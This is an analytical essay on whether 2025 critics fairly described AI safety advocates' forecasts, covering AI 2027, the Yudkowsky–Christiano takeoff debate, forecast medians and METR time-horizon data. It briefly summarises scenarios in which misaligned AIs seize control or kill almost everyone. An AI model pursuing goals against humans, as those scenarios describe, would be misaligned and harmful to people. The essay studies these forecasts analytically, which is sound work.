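# Did AI safety advocates predict what their critics in 2025 said they predicted?

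## The 2025 slowdown argument and how to check an attributed forecast

The slowdown argument is that AI progress had stalled or disappointed by the second half of 2025, so warnings about advanced AI were wrong. It spread after OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Critics aimed it at safety advocates, meaning the researchers, forecasters and campaigners who publicly argue that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Critics often call them "doomers".

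The argument has a technical part, about how fast AI was improving, and a historical part, about what safety advocates had predicted. The historical part can be checked, because many of these advocates had published dates and probabilities before GPT-5 came out. But critics who sum up someone else's view in a sentence tend to leave out the details needed to tell whether their criticism addresses a real forecast.

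### The launch of GPT-5

On launch day OpenAI also withdrew several older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o, which had been the default for most users. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, found that this loss was the biggest single complaint on Reddit's ChatGPT forum. GPT-5 also relied on a router, software that decides which version of the model should answer each question, and the router broke down for part of the first day. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted in a post reproduced by Willison (2025) that, as a result, "GPT-5 seemed way dumber". Altman promised higher usage limits and let paying subscribers go back to GPT-4o, but by 12 August the magazine Fortune was covering the backlash in Goldman's (2025) *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*.

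Within about a week, annoyance with GPT-5 had turned into a general narrative that the model was underwhelming and that AI was fast approaching its limits, according to *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences*, an issue of the AI policy newsletter Transformer. The newsletter disagreed, because GPT-5 was not a significantly bigger model, which gave little reason to expect a major leap, and because it sat on the existing trend in time horizons measured by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes with a stated success rate, such as 50% or 80%. The same issue also reported METR's caution that the AI agents of early 2025 often wrote code that worked but that nobody could easily use as it stood, so scores of this kind may have overstated the models' practical value.

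Frequent releases probably added to the letdown, because users had already seen most of the gains in small steps before GPT-5. Mowshowitz (2025), in *Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress*, quotes the research organisation Epoch AI as observing that OpenAI released few major updates between GPT-3 and GPT-4, while the leading companies released many intermediate models between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

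Critics then moved from the product to the predictions. David Sacks, a technology investor and then the White House's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X on 9 August that "Doomer narratives were wrong", as Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* reported. His White House colleague Sriram Krishnan said the notion of imminent artificial general intelligence (AGI) had been "effectively proven wrong". AGI is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work about as well as skilled humans. In September, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry's methods, argued in the New York Times that AGI by 2027 now looked unlikely.

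The year 2027 became well known partly because of *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published on 3 April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with the forecaster Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander. It tells a detailed story in which AI agents improve through 2025 and 2026, take over coding at a fictional American company in 2027, and then speed up AI research so much that AI surpasses the best humans at every cognitive task within about a year. The story has two endings. In one, the United States and China keep racing, and AIs whose goals conflict with human ones kill almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down and switches to a safer design, and its AIs do not turn against humans.

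### Milestones, timelines and takeoff

Forecasts about AI name different events, and the definition can matter more than the forecaster. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median date for AGI was 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition. (A median date is the date by which a forecaster gives a 50% chance that the event has happened.)

Kokotajlo's group often forecasts something narrower than AGI. In *Timelines Forecast*, a supplement to AI 2027, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) forecast when the leading company would have a superhuman coder. A company has one if, with 5% of its computing budget, it could run thirty times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent finishing the coding tasks of AI research thirty times as fast as the company's best engineer. The definition doesn't require the agents to decide which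 experiments are worth running, so a superhuman coder need not be an AGI. Since December 2025 the group has used a simpler milestone, the automated coder, which can replace a company's entire coding staff. The most advanced milestone is superintelligence, an AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

A timeline is a forecast of when such a milestone arrives. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it, and a fast takeoff lasts months or less. A late timeline doesn't rule out a quick takeoff. In December 2025 Lifland put his median date for the automated coder in mid-2032 and gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow it within a year and a 60% chance that it would follow within three. A disappointing product in 2025 may count against an early date for the automated coder, but it is much weaker evidence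 about how quickly AI would improve afterwards. AI 2027 has a takeoff of about a year, and Kokotajlo's group thought it could plausibly go up to about five times slower or faster.

### Stories, forecasts and conditions

A scenario is a detailed story of one possible future, and every added detail makes the whole story less likely to come true. In AXRP's *50* (2026), the fiftieth episode of a podcast on AI safety research, Lifland said the team wanted the story to be as plausible as it could be at that level of detail. They tried to write down what they thought most likely on the large questions, such as the date and whether the AIs would share human goals, but they had to choose smaller details that they considered improbable. For example, Lifland recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that the AIs acquire in the story.

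He also pointed out that choosing the most likely event at every step would not produce a likely story. If something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening in any month, the chance that it happens at least once in two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%. But a story that picks the most likely outcome for each month will contain no such event. A realistic scenario therefore needs some surprises, though each one individually will probably be wrong.

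Critics can still fairly test AI 2027 against events. Its preface calls the story a best guess, gives "predictive accuracy" as the goal and presents concrete predictions as a way to find out years later who was right. But Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) also hedged in the original foreword, writing that "much of this is guesswork" and calling it "strikingly plausible" that superintelligence could arrive by the end of the decade. On launch day, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", faster than the team's median expectation but too likely to rule out. Treating its plot as what the whole team expected to happen on schedule would therefore misstate the forecast.

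Some warnings are conditional claims of the form "if anyone builds X, Y follows," with no date for X. A dry summer does not refute an engineer who warned that a dam would burst if the water rose above a certain line. Dated forecasts can carry conditions too. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed no large catastrophe such as a pandemic or nuclear war, no slowdown imposed by governments or the companies themselves, and no serious supply chain disruption. A later revision of the group's dates, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), holds only if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Conditions like these can excuse a bad forecast, so it matters that the forecaster stated them in advance.

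### Median date and modal year

The modal year is the single year a forecaster considers most likely. People often confuse it with the median date, but the two can be far apart. Suppose that at the start of 2025 a forecaster publishes the following probabilities for the arrival of AGI. She spreads the remaining 50% over the years from 2030 on and the possibility that AGI never arrives, giving no single later year more than a few per cent.

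| Arrival of AGI | Her probability | Running total | Recalculated if 2025 ends without AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2% | 2% | – |
| 2026 | 8% | 10% | 8.2% |
| 2027 | 17% | 27% | 17.3% |
| 2028 | 13% | 40% | 13.3% |
| 2029 | 10% | 50% | 10.2% |
| Later or never | 50% | 100% | 51.0% |

Her modal year is 2027, and her median date, when the cumulative probability reaches 50%, is the end of 2029. The two dates differ because her forecast has a long tail of later years, which makes the median later without changing the mode. One journalist can therefore write "she predicts 2027" and another "she expects it around 2030" about the same forecast. Neither phrase conveys that she thought AGI in 2027 was improbable. She gave an 83% chance that it would not arrive in 2027 and a 73% chance that it would not have arrived by the end of that year.

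A year without AGI can count against one forecast that AGI is coming soon and barely affect another. If 2025 passes without AGI, the forecaster who gave it a 2% chance that year removes the 2% and divides the remaining probabilities by 0.98, so that they add up to 100% again. Her most likely year stays the same, and her median moves just past the end of 2029. She has learned very little, because she was already 98% sure that AGI wouldn't arrive in 2025, though the quality of that year's models might move her further in either direction. Suppose another forecaster had given AGI a 60% chance in 2025. The outcome was 2.45 times as likely on her forecast as on his (98% against 40%), which is real evidence against his.

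The real forecasts of April 2025 had the same lopsided shape. Lifland's median date for the superhuman coder was 2030, with an 80% interval from 2026 to beyond 2050, but the models he and Jurkovic had built all placed 2027 among the most likely years. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), the AI Futures Project defines the median and the mode and complains that newspapers had compared an old mode with a new median. This mix-up is part of the dispute over AI 2027's title.

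### Four questions and four verdicts

When a critic says that certain people predicted something and that it failed to happen, four questions sort out most of the confusion:

1. Who said it?
2. What event did they name?
3. By when did they expect it, and with what probability?
4. On what condition?

The forecaster's name matters because people grouped together as "doomers" can share a worry and still disagree by years. *Timelines Forecast* alone gives three median dates for the superhuman coder: 2030 from Lifland, 2028 from Jurkovic and 2033 from a group of three professional forecasters. Some of the boldest dates also came from companies that build AI. AI 2027's preface noted that the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. A critic who attributes an executive's date to safety advocates has to show that they shared it.

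Forecasts with dates and probabilities are hard to check mostly because their wording is vague. Mowshowitz thinks Krishnan's verdict on "imminent" AGI is reasonable if the word means within six months or perhaps a year, and wrong if it means within a few years. Supporters of an early date can be just as vague. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, the AI safety group Redwood Research had to ask what probability Anthropic attached to its own prediction, since some of the company's statements, such as "we expect", sounded like more than 50% and others read differently. When a forecaster never gave a number, it is more honest to quote the words without adding one.

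The answers determine how to judge the attribution. It is accurate if safety advocates published the claim before the events that supposedly refuted it, with roughly the event, date and confidence that the critic reports. It is partly accurate if they made a real forecast but the critic has changed something important, such as presenting the year a forecaster thought most likely as a firm expectation, or one person's view as a movement's. It is misattributed if the safety advocates in question never made the claim, whether or not somebody else did.

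The remaining verdict, "not yet due", applies to a real forecast whose deadline has not passed, or to a warning whose condition has not been met. Mowshowitz compares people who rush to call such forecasts dead to a man who hears in 1906 that the risk of a great-power war is growing, and announces in 1911 that the danger was imaginary. The comparison is persuasive partly because we know the war came. A forecast that is not yet due may still turn out to be wrong.

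## "A single runaway AI": David Sacks's claim of August 2025

On 9 August 2025, two days after GPT-5 came out, David Sacks wrote that "doomers" had predicted a rapid takeoff in which the leading AI model would use its intelligence to improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become a "godlike superintelligence". The full text appears in *David Sacks is correct*, an approving post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution.

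Sacks gave three reasons for thinking the opposite had happened. The leading models had similar benchmark scores. Companies kept overtaking each other with their latest versions, which he thought should be impossible once one had achieved a rapid takeoff. And models were developing different strengths, in coding, mathematics or personality, whereas the "doomers" had supposedly expected one model to become all-knowing.

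He did not claim that AI progress had stalled. He praised "strong improvement in quality, usability, and price/performance", and the blogger who reprinted him was also pleased with GPT-5. Their complaint was about who would end up with the power. Sacks called the situation "Goldilocks", because five major American companies were competing at the frontier and open-source models offered 80–90% of the capability at 10–20% of the cost. He quoted the entrepreneur Balaji Srinivasan, who expected a balance of power between many combinations of humans and AIs, with no single dominant AGI. (Sacks also dismissed predictions of mass job losses.)

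Sacks qualified his claim after the post's first line. He wrote that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change", and he saw no guarantee that capabilities would stay so evenly spread. Axios noted that in the dot-com years Google came to dominate a search industry that had already looked settled. *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate* (Lichtenberg, 2025), in Fortune, summarised Sacks as arguing that the spiral into uncontrollable superintelligence "hasn't come to pass". That is a weaker claim than "the Doomer narratives were wrong", because a prediction that hasn't come true may be about a date still ahead.

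### The case for one dominant system

Some safety advocates did expect roughly what Sacks described. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, gave the fullest early statement of this view in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He asked what happens when an AI can use its own intelligence to become more intelligent. He thought the answer depended on how much further improvement each improvement makes possible.

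He introduced the idea with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. A reactor's k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. The reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons arrive with a delay. With a slightly higher k, enough to reach 1.0006 without counting the delayed neutrons, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

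Yudkowsky used k to sort the possible futures, though he said he wasn't arguing that intelligence works like uranium. With k below 1, an AI's attempts to improve itself soon peter out. With k slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up economic growth, and no single system matters much. With k far above 1, the first system to reach that point improves so quickly that he called the result an intelligence explosion.

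A fast takeoff need not have a single winner, so Yudkowsky described two extremes. In the "local" one, a handful of secretive projects build AIs too different to exchange improvements, and one project finds a crucial algorithm before the rest. In the "global" one, many similar AIs trade improvements freely, and those that fall behind can easily catch up. Yudkowsky leaned towards the local version, mostly because he expected the returns to be large enough to outweigh everything else. The local version would end in what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, a single power that controls the world. But Yudkowsky granted that the global version had become more credible to him because of the rapid progress of open-source chess programs and years of counterarguments from the economist Robin Hanson.

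Sacks's summary leaves out how small the winner's lead could be before the takeoff. In Yudkowsky's local scenario, the nearest competitor might be only seven days behind when the takeoff begins, and the leader then pulls too far ahead to be caught.

A close race before takeoff can still lead to a runaway winner afterwards. Suppose that two companies follow the same path, one of them four weeks behind the other, and that their AIs' research ability doubles every year. The leader is then about 5% ahead, which customers may not notice. If the doubling time shrinks to a week, the same four-week lead makes the leader's AI sixteen times as capable as its rival's. This example is simplified, since real companies wouldn't follow identical paths, and the one behind might copy or steal what it needs.

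Yudkowsky wrote about when this would happen: "I don't know which decade and you don't know either!" He reported that his median date and that of fellow researcher Carl Shulman were 45 years apart.

### The case for a gradual, crowded takeoff

Other people worried about AI thought Yudkowsky was wrong about both the speed and the single winner. Paul Christiano is a prominent researcher in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that progress would accelerate continuously across many actors rather than come from a breakthrough within a small group.

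He turned his view into a testable prediction that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. The world economy was then growing at just under 3% a year, a rate that doubles it in about 25 years. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year. The "slow" takeoff is therefore slow only compared with Yudkowsky's, and would still be the fastest economic growth in history.

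Christiano's main argument was that a slightly worse version of any powerful technology usually comes first and is already valuable. If someone can raise a sum of money to build an AI capable of taking over the world, someone could have profited six months earlier by raising half as much to build a less powerful AI that would still transform the world. So other very powerful systems should already be in use by the time the most powerful ones arrive. He applied the same reasoning to self-improvement, arguing that an AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before one that is great at it.

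When Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the essay, Yudkowsky replied that the mediocre version might come only a month earlier, or even an hour. He said that chimpanzees have most of the biological equipment of human intelligence but do not get a tenth of the way to the Moon. He also expected the decisive system to be a research prototype, far ahead of anything on sale, and expected world economic output to stay on trend until the world ended abruptly. His position is therefore hard to test in advance, and comparisons of commercial products, including Sacks's benchmark scores, could not count for much against it.

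In response to the chimpanzee comparison, Christiano argued that evolution was never selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could unlock those abilities. AI companies, by contrast, are trying to make their products useful, and would be unlikely to overlook an easy change that made them ten times better. Scott Alexander, who later joined the AI 2027 team, reviewed the debate in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* and came away thinking that the chimpanzee comparison deserved little weight.

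Alexander also explained the political stakes. In a fast takeoff, whoever has the first such AI controls what happens, while in a slow one, governments and large companies compete as usual and people can see the danger coming. Christiano leaned towards the slow version but still gave the fast one about a one-in-three chance. He acknowledged in another post, *Arguments about fast takeoff*, that many people in AI safety strongly disagreed with him. Sacks therefore attributed to "doomers" as a group a view they had been arguing about among themselves since at least 2008, when Yudkowsky debated Hanson.

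A takeoff involving many AIs is not necessarily safe either. Yudkowsky pointed out that in his global scenario the AIs would share improvements with each other but would tend to leave out humans, whose brains cannot install them. The balance of power that Srinivasan hoped for depends on humans having a place in it, and the number of competing companies in 2025 doesn't show whether they will.

### What leapfrogging can refute

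Part of Sacks's reasoning is sound. If one company's AI had begun to improve itself explosively, competitors should have found that company very hard to overtake. In August 2025 AI companies were regularly overtaking each other, so it is reasonable to conclude that no such takeoff was under way.

His conclusion that "the Doomer narratives were wrong" follows from this only if someone had predicted that the takeoff would have begun by August 2025, and the best-known forecasts did not predict that.

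| Forecast | Expected course | Who is ahead | When takeoff begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2013 | Explosive self-improvement once the returns are high enough | Probably a single system | Unknown, even to the decade |
| Christiano, 2018 | Output doubles in four years before it doubles in one | Many companies and governments | The test sets an order of events, not a date |
| AI 2027, April 2025 | About a year from automated coding to superintelligence | One American company, with China close behind | 2027 in the story |

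AI 2027, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, is the forecast Sacks had the best chance of refuting, because it gave dates and came out four months before his post. In the scenario, the leading company automates coding in March 2027, and the takeoff follows over the rest of that year. Kokotajlo's median date for the intelligence explosion was a year later, in 2028, according to the launch-day post on Astral Codex Ten.

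The part of the story set before 2027 contains much of what Sacks offered as evidence against it. In early 2026, several competitors release AIs that match or beat the model the leading company offered to the public in late 2025, and one of these AIs has open weights, so anyone can download and run it. Late in 2026, the other companies again seem to be catching up, until the leader releases a cheaper and more adaptable model.

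AI 2027 doesn't end with one company alone at the top, either. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal the leader's most advanced model, and China stays nearly level with the United States through the arms race that follows. Sacks's description of a leader far ahead of everyone else fits its lead over American competitors much better than its lead over China.

His point about specialisation is weaker still. An AI has to be good at AI research to start a takeoff, but it doesn't have to know everything. The fictional company builds models for AI research, and its early 2026 model solves well-specified coding problems extremely quickly but struggles with video games it hasn't played before. Even after coding is fully automated, the AIs are still weak at judging which experiments are worth running. The fact that models had different strengths in 2025 is therefore not evidence against this forecast.

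Clustering is some evidence against Yudkowsky's local scenario. The industry of 2025 looked more like his global one, with similar products, small leads and companies that caught up quickly. If that persists as AI takes over more of the research, a single winner becomes less likely. But the industry could also look like this until shortly before a takeoff, so the evidence should lower confidence in a single winner without ruling it out.

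Sacks's attribution is partly accurate. Yudkowsky leaned towards expecting one runaway system, and AI 2027 described a rapid takeoff led by one company. But Sacks presented this as the view of "doomers" in general, and in August 2025 he treated the prediction as though it had already failed, when AI 2027's takeoff was not yet due.

### How far ahead the leader was

Sacks was right about how close the top American AI companies were in 2025, and AI 2027 was wrong. AI 2027 put the leading company's competitors 3 to 9 months behind. A later review by the same team, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026), estimated the real lead at zero to two months, below even the low end of that range.

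One reader of the grading thought that this still conceded too little. He wrote that the companies had concentrated on different things and were ahead in different areas, so he doubted that any of them was in the lead overall. He added that the grading did not specify which company was meant. His argument is close to Sacks's point about specialisation, which has more force here because a forecast of the leader's margin is hard to score if there is no overall leader.

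The top position also changes quickly on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into a single score for each model. GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. In 2026, The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year...* reported that the leader had changed 17 times since February 2024 and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

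These numbers support Sacks's description of the market, but they track models, and his argument was about companies. A company that replaces its own leading model with a better one can add to the count and shorten the old model's stay at the top without any competitor overtaking it. Seventeen changes at the top in a little over two years are therefore a sign of rapid progress as well as close competition. The count also doesn't show how large any of the leads were.

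The forecast was more accurate about China. AI 2027 puts the leading Chinese company about six months behind the best American models in mid-2026. Epoch AI found that since 2023 Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. That average falls within the 3 to 9 months that AI 2027 gave for competitors in general. AI 2027 was wrong to predict similar gaps between American companies.

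Sacks was right that a smaller lead makes it less likely that one company outruns the rest. But it can also make the race more dangerous, because a leader that is only a few weeks ahead has little time to stop for safety work before a competitor passes it. Sacks treated close competition as good news that "the Doomers did not expect", but AI 2027 had already described a near-tie between the United States and China that pushes both to cut corners on safety.

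### Whether AI was speeding up AI research

Whether AI is accelerating AI research is a better test of the takeoff forecast than how the companies rank. The companies could all remain equally advanced while their AIs did more and more of the research, and the takeoff would then begin at several companies at once.

AI 2027 quantifies this with a progress multiplier, which compares the speed of algorithmic progress with AI help to the speed without it. At a multiplier of 1.5, a company makes as much progress in a week as it would in a week and a half without AI help. The multiplier covers the whole research process, including the time experiments take to run. In the scenario, the leading company reaches 1.5 in early 2026, about 2 by the end of that year, 3 in January 2027 and 4 in March 2027, when coding is fully automated.

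In its own grading, the AI Futures Project judged that reality was behind this schedule at the beginning of 2026. It had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025, so its new estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as its old one for the start of the story. A critic who had argued in August 2025 that AI was speeding up research less than AI 2027 assumed would have made a stronger case than Sacks did.

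The measurements behind such estimates were poor, and they disagreed. In a randomised controlled trial by METR, experienced open-source developers took longer to do tasks when they could use the AI coding tools of early 2025. Anthropic later surveyed its technical staff, and the median answer was that AI doubled their coding output. The survey covered newer tools than the trial, but it relied on people's impressions of their own productivity rather than on measured working time. One commenter on the grading cited the document that Anthropic published with its model Claude Opus 4.6, which gave reported speed-ups of 30% to 700%.

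Even a true doubling of coding speed would not double the speed of research. Suppose that half of a project's time goes to coding and half to waiting for experiments. Coding twice as fast would cut the total time by a quarter, making the project about 1.33 times as fast. Even infinitely fast coding would make it only twice as fast. The AI Futures Project similarly discounted the survey because companies have limited computing power for experiments. AI 2027 already included this limit. In March 2027 of its scenario, the fictional company has the equivalent of 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each working thirty times as fast, but its algorithmic progress is only four times as fast as it would be without AI.

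In the same grading, the authors estimated that AI had moved at about 65% of their story's speed in 2025. If that pace continued, the story's takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Because they expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in later years, they adjusted that range to mid-2028 to mid-2030. They planned to watch studies of AI's effect on research productivity through 2026, but guessed that at the end of that year it would still be hard to say with high confidence whether a takeoff would begin in 2027.

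## "AGI is imminent": the dates safety researchers had published by August 2025

In August 2025, Krishnan said the idea of imminent AGI was a harmful distraction and "now effectively proven wrong." He gave no date and named no forecaster. The only evidence Mowshowitz had heard him give was GPT-5.

Gary Marcus (2025) made a fuller case in the New York Times on 3 September, in *The Fever Dream of Imminent ‘Superintelligence’ Is Finally Breaking*. He argued that the industry had bet on scaling, the idea that training models on ever more data and hardware would eventually produce AGI. He thought the bet was failing. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, had 100 times as much training as Grok 2 but was only moderately better, and Meta's much larger Llama 4 had mostly disappointed. After GPT-5, he wrote, "the chances of A.G.I.’s arrival by 2027 now seem remote".

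Marcus accused Sam Altman, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and "countless other tech leaders and investors" of putting too much faith in scaling. He named no safety researcher, and he wanted new laws to make AI companies pay for the harm they cause.

### What "imminent" would have to mean

As Mowshowitz argued, GPT-5 was good evidence only against AGI within months or perhaps a year. OpenAI had just released a new flagship model that wasn't AGI, so the company was unlikely to release AGI before the end of the year. GPT-5 was much weaker evidence against AGI by 2028 or 2030, because companies would have time to train several more generations of models before then. It was also a poor guide to what more computing power could do, because it wasn't a much bigger model and, as Transformer noted, OpenAI's giant new computing clusters had yet to produce results.

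Marcus was more precise than Krishnan, but "by 2027" can mean before 2027 begins (sixteen months away) or before it ends (twenty-eight months away). Some people who worry about AI would have agreed with him on either reading. Mowshowitz treated AGI in 2026 as practically impossible and said he would give large odds against 2027. A remote chance in the near term can also grow over a longer period. At a constant rate, a 2% chance over sixteen months becomes about 7% over five years.

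The definition of AGI also matters. Marcus's essay describes AGI as an AI that is as smart and flexible as any human expert. *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the researchers who popularised the term in the early 2000s required only a system that could reliably do any cognitive task a competent human can. An AI could meet those researchers' standard years before it met Marcus's.

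Marcus expects AGI eventually. When the forecaster Peter Wildeford asked him about a range of 4 to 15 years, Marcus said they might agree on 8 to 15, and that 4 still seemed "awfully unlikely". Counted from September 2025, 8 to 15 years means 2033 to 2040.

### The dates on record

Several safety researchers had published dates that can be compared with his. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research published his dates in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). Ajeya Cotra published hers in 2020, when she worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research. This section also includes dates from Metaculus, a website that combines the forecasts of many users, taken second-hand from *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, an essay sceptical of early AGI.

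| Who | Milestone | Median or range | Where and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion | 2028 | Astral Codex Ten, April 2025 |
| Eli Lifland | Superhuman coder | 2030 (80% interval from 2026 to beyond 2050) | *Timelines Forecast*, April 2025 |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | AGI, on a typical definition | 2031, loosely held | *Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress*, September 2025 |
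| Metaculus | AGI | 2030 early in 2025, 2033 later that year | *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* |
| Ryan Greenblatt | Full automation of AI research and development | 45% chance by the start of 2033 | Redwood Research, August 2025 |
| Ajeya Cotra | Transformative AI, with effects comparable to the industrial revolution | About 2050 | Her 2020 report; she later chose an earlier date |
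| Gary Marcus, for comparison | AGI | 2033 to 2040 | Exchange on X, by September 2025 |

All of these medians are 2028 or later. Marcus's range begins in the year that Metaculus later settled on. Greenblatt put the chance that AI would have automated AI research by the start of that year at slightly below 50%. Marcus disagrees much more with Kokotajlo, whose median was only three years away.

Other safety researchers made bolder predictions. *2025 in AI predictions*, part of a yearly series that collects and grades forecasts, quotes Andrew Critch as giving a 75% chance of AGI by the end of 2028. He defined AGI as AI that can replace humans, at lower cost, in most jobs, with more weight given to powerful jobs. Nikola Jurkovic, who worked on AI 2027's timelines, gave the end of 2029 as his median date for AI that beats humans at more than 95% of current intellectual work. A critic could therefore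 fairly say that a good number of safety advocates expected something like AGI before 2030.

These numbers are less firm than they look. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a discussion between researchers, one participant admitted that their median estimate for the arrival of superintelligence depended on who they had been talking to. It was decades away after conversations with some colleagues, and less than ten years away after talking to Kokotajlo.

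### Whether anyone expected AGI in 2025

Mowshowitz claimed that "approximately zero people" had a median date for AGI in 2025 or earlier. Marcus's *GPT-5 overdue, overhyped and underwhelming*, written two days after GPT-5 launched, had said that "loads of people" seemed to sincerely expect it to be AGI. Both could be right, because people who got excited before the launch had not necessarily published forecasts.

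*2025 in AI predictions* includes two people who come close to being exceptions. In 2024 Elon Musk said that AI would "probably" be smarter than any single human the following year. The programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025, though he defined AGI as a program that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as well as he could. Both predictions failed. Taelin was promoting his company's work. Musk is harder to classify, because he has warned about AI catastrophe for years and also runs an AI company. Altman also suggested in late 2024 that AGI might come in 2025.

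A median can also hide a sizeable chance of an early arrival. In July 2025 one participant in an online discussion of Greenblatt's forecasts recalled having given AGI a double-digit percentage chance in each of 2024, 2025 and 2026. A year without AGI would give someone with that view more reason to revise their forecast than it would give anyone in the table.

If Krishnan meant AGI within months and was referring to safety advocates, he misattributed the forecast, because none of the advocates in the table thought AGI was likely that soon. If he meant within a few years, several of them did expect it, but the dates they forecast had not yet arrived.

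### How much a year without AGI should change

If 2025 ends without AGI, the invented forecaster from the opening section lowers her chance of AGI by the end of 2029 only from 50% to 48/98, or about 49%.

Later years will be a much stronger test of her forecast, because she gave them more probability. If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2026, the same calculation gives 40/90, or about 44%. If it hasn't arrived by the end of 2027, her most likely year, the result is 23/73, or about 32%, and by the end of 2028 it is 10/60, or about 17%. Critics will then have a strong case against her, even if she never said that AGI was certain.

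But this calculation uses only the fact that AGI had not arrived and leaves out how good the year's models were. A disappointing model is evidence that the trend itself is slower than she thought, and this is the better argument for Marcus and Krishnan's position.

How much better depends on how surprising the model would be if AGI were close. Suppose she starts at 49% and decides that a model as modest as GPT-5 was only half as likely if AGI arrives by 2029 as if it doesn't. Her estimate falls to about 32%, roughly where two more years without AGI would have taken it. If she decides such a model was 90% as likely, her estimate falls only to about 46%. A critic therefore has to show that GPT-5 fell short of where models needed to be in August 2025 for AGI to arrive early.

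### Why Greenblatt lowered his forecast

Shortly before GPT-5 launched, Greenblatt guessed that it would have a time horizon of 2 hours and 45 minutes at 50% success. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had a time horizon of an hour and a half, and time horizons had recently been doubling every four months, which implied three hours for GPT-5. He guessed slightly lower, partly because of early reports about the model. He thought anything above six hours was plausible but unlikely.

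METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes, or about 2 hours and 41 minutes excluding spurious failures. GPT-5, which critics said had refuted safety advocates, did almost exactly as well as one of those advocates had predicted.

Even so, Greenblatt became less confident that AI would soon automate its own research. At the start of 2025 he had given a 25% chance of full automation by the start of 2029 and 50% by the start of 2033. In August he lowered these to 15% and 45%. When a reader suggested he was reading too much into one model, he replied on the Redwood Research (2025) blog that the change "isn't mostly from GPT-5". The GPT-5 launch had only prompted him to write down what he had learned over the year.

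He had thought it plausible that 2025 would bring unusually fast progress, because companies could greatly increase their use of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at a task, and might also get more out of larger training runs. If both had gone well, models might have reached a time horizon of eight hours by August. Instead, progress was somewhat faster than usual, with no very large jump.

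The early date also required several things to happen quickly. Greenblatt thought that AI would first have to complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability. For AI to do so by the start of 2028, the length of the tasks it could complete would have to double every 96 days, and he gave that about a 25% chance. He expected a doubling every 170 days, and at that rate reaching month-long tasks would take four years. After that, he thought it would probably take more than another year to automate research engineering, and perhaps three to eighteen months more to automate the rest of AI research.

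Greenblatt lowered his probability for 2033 much less, because the same evidence counted against a slowdown. Time horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer term. He warned that o3 alone might explain the faster pace, but he still took the year as a sign that fairly rapid progress would continue, and as evidence that AI had not levelled off shortly after GPT-4.

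Greenblatt doubted that GPT-5 rested on a substantially better pretrained model, meaning one that had learned more from the first stage of training on huge amounts of text. He took this as some evidence that OpenAI no longer expected much from that stage. Marcus made a similar argument when critics of the Times essay objected that GPT-5 wasn't a scaled-up model. He answered that a decision not to scale would itself be a sign of diminishing returns. But Marcus thought the field needed new ideas from cognitive science, while Greenblatt expected progress to continue at about the pace of the previous two years.

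Greenblatt also disagreed with Kokotajlo about whether each doubling of the time horizon would be easier than the last. Kokotajlo thought there was about a 35% chance that easier doublings would make horizons grow twice as fast as Greenblatt expected, and Greenblatt put the chance at 10% or 15%. This disagreement partly explains their different dates for AGI, and GPT-5 did little to settle it.

### METR's measurements since GPT-5

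GPT-5 was also in line with METR's longer record, as Transformer noted when the model launched. In July 2026, Wiblin (2026) agreed in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that GPT-5 was on trend, although the public saw it as a massive flop.

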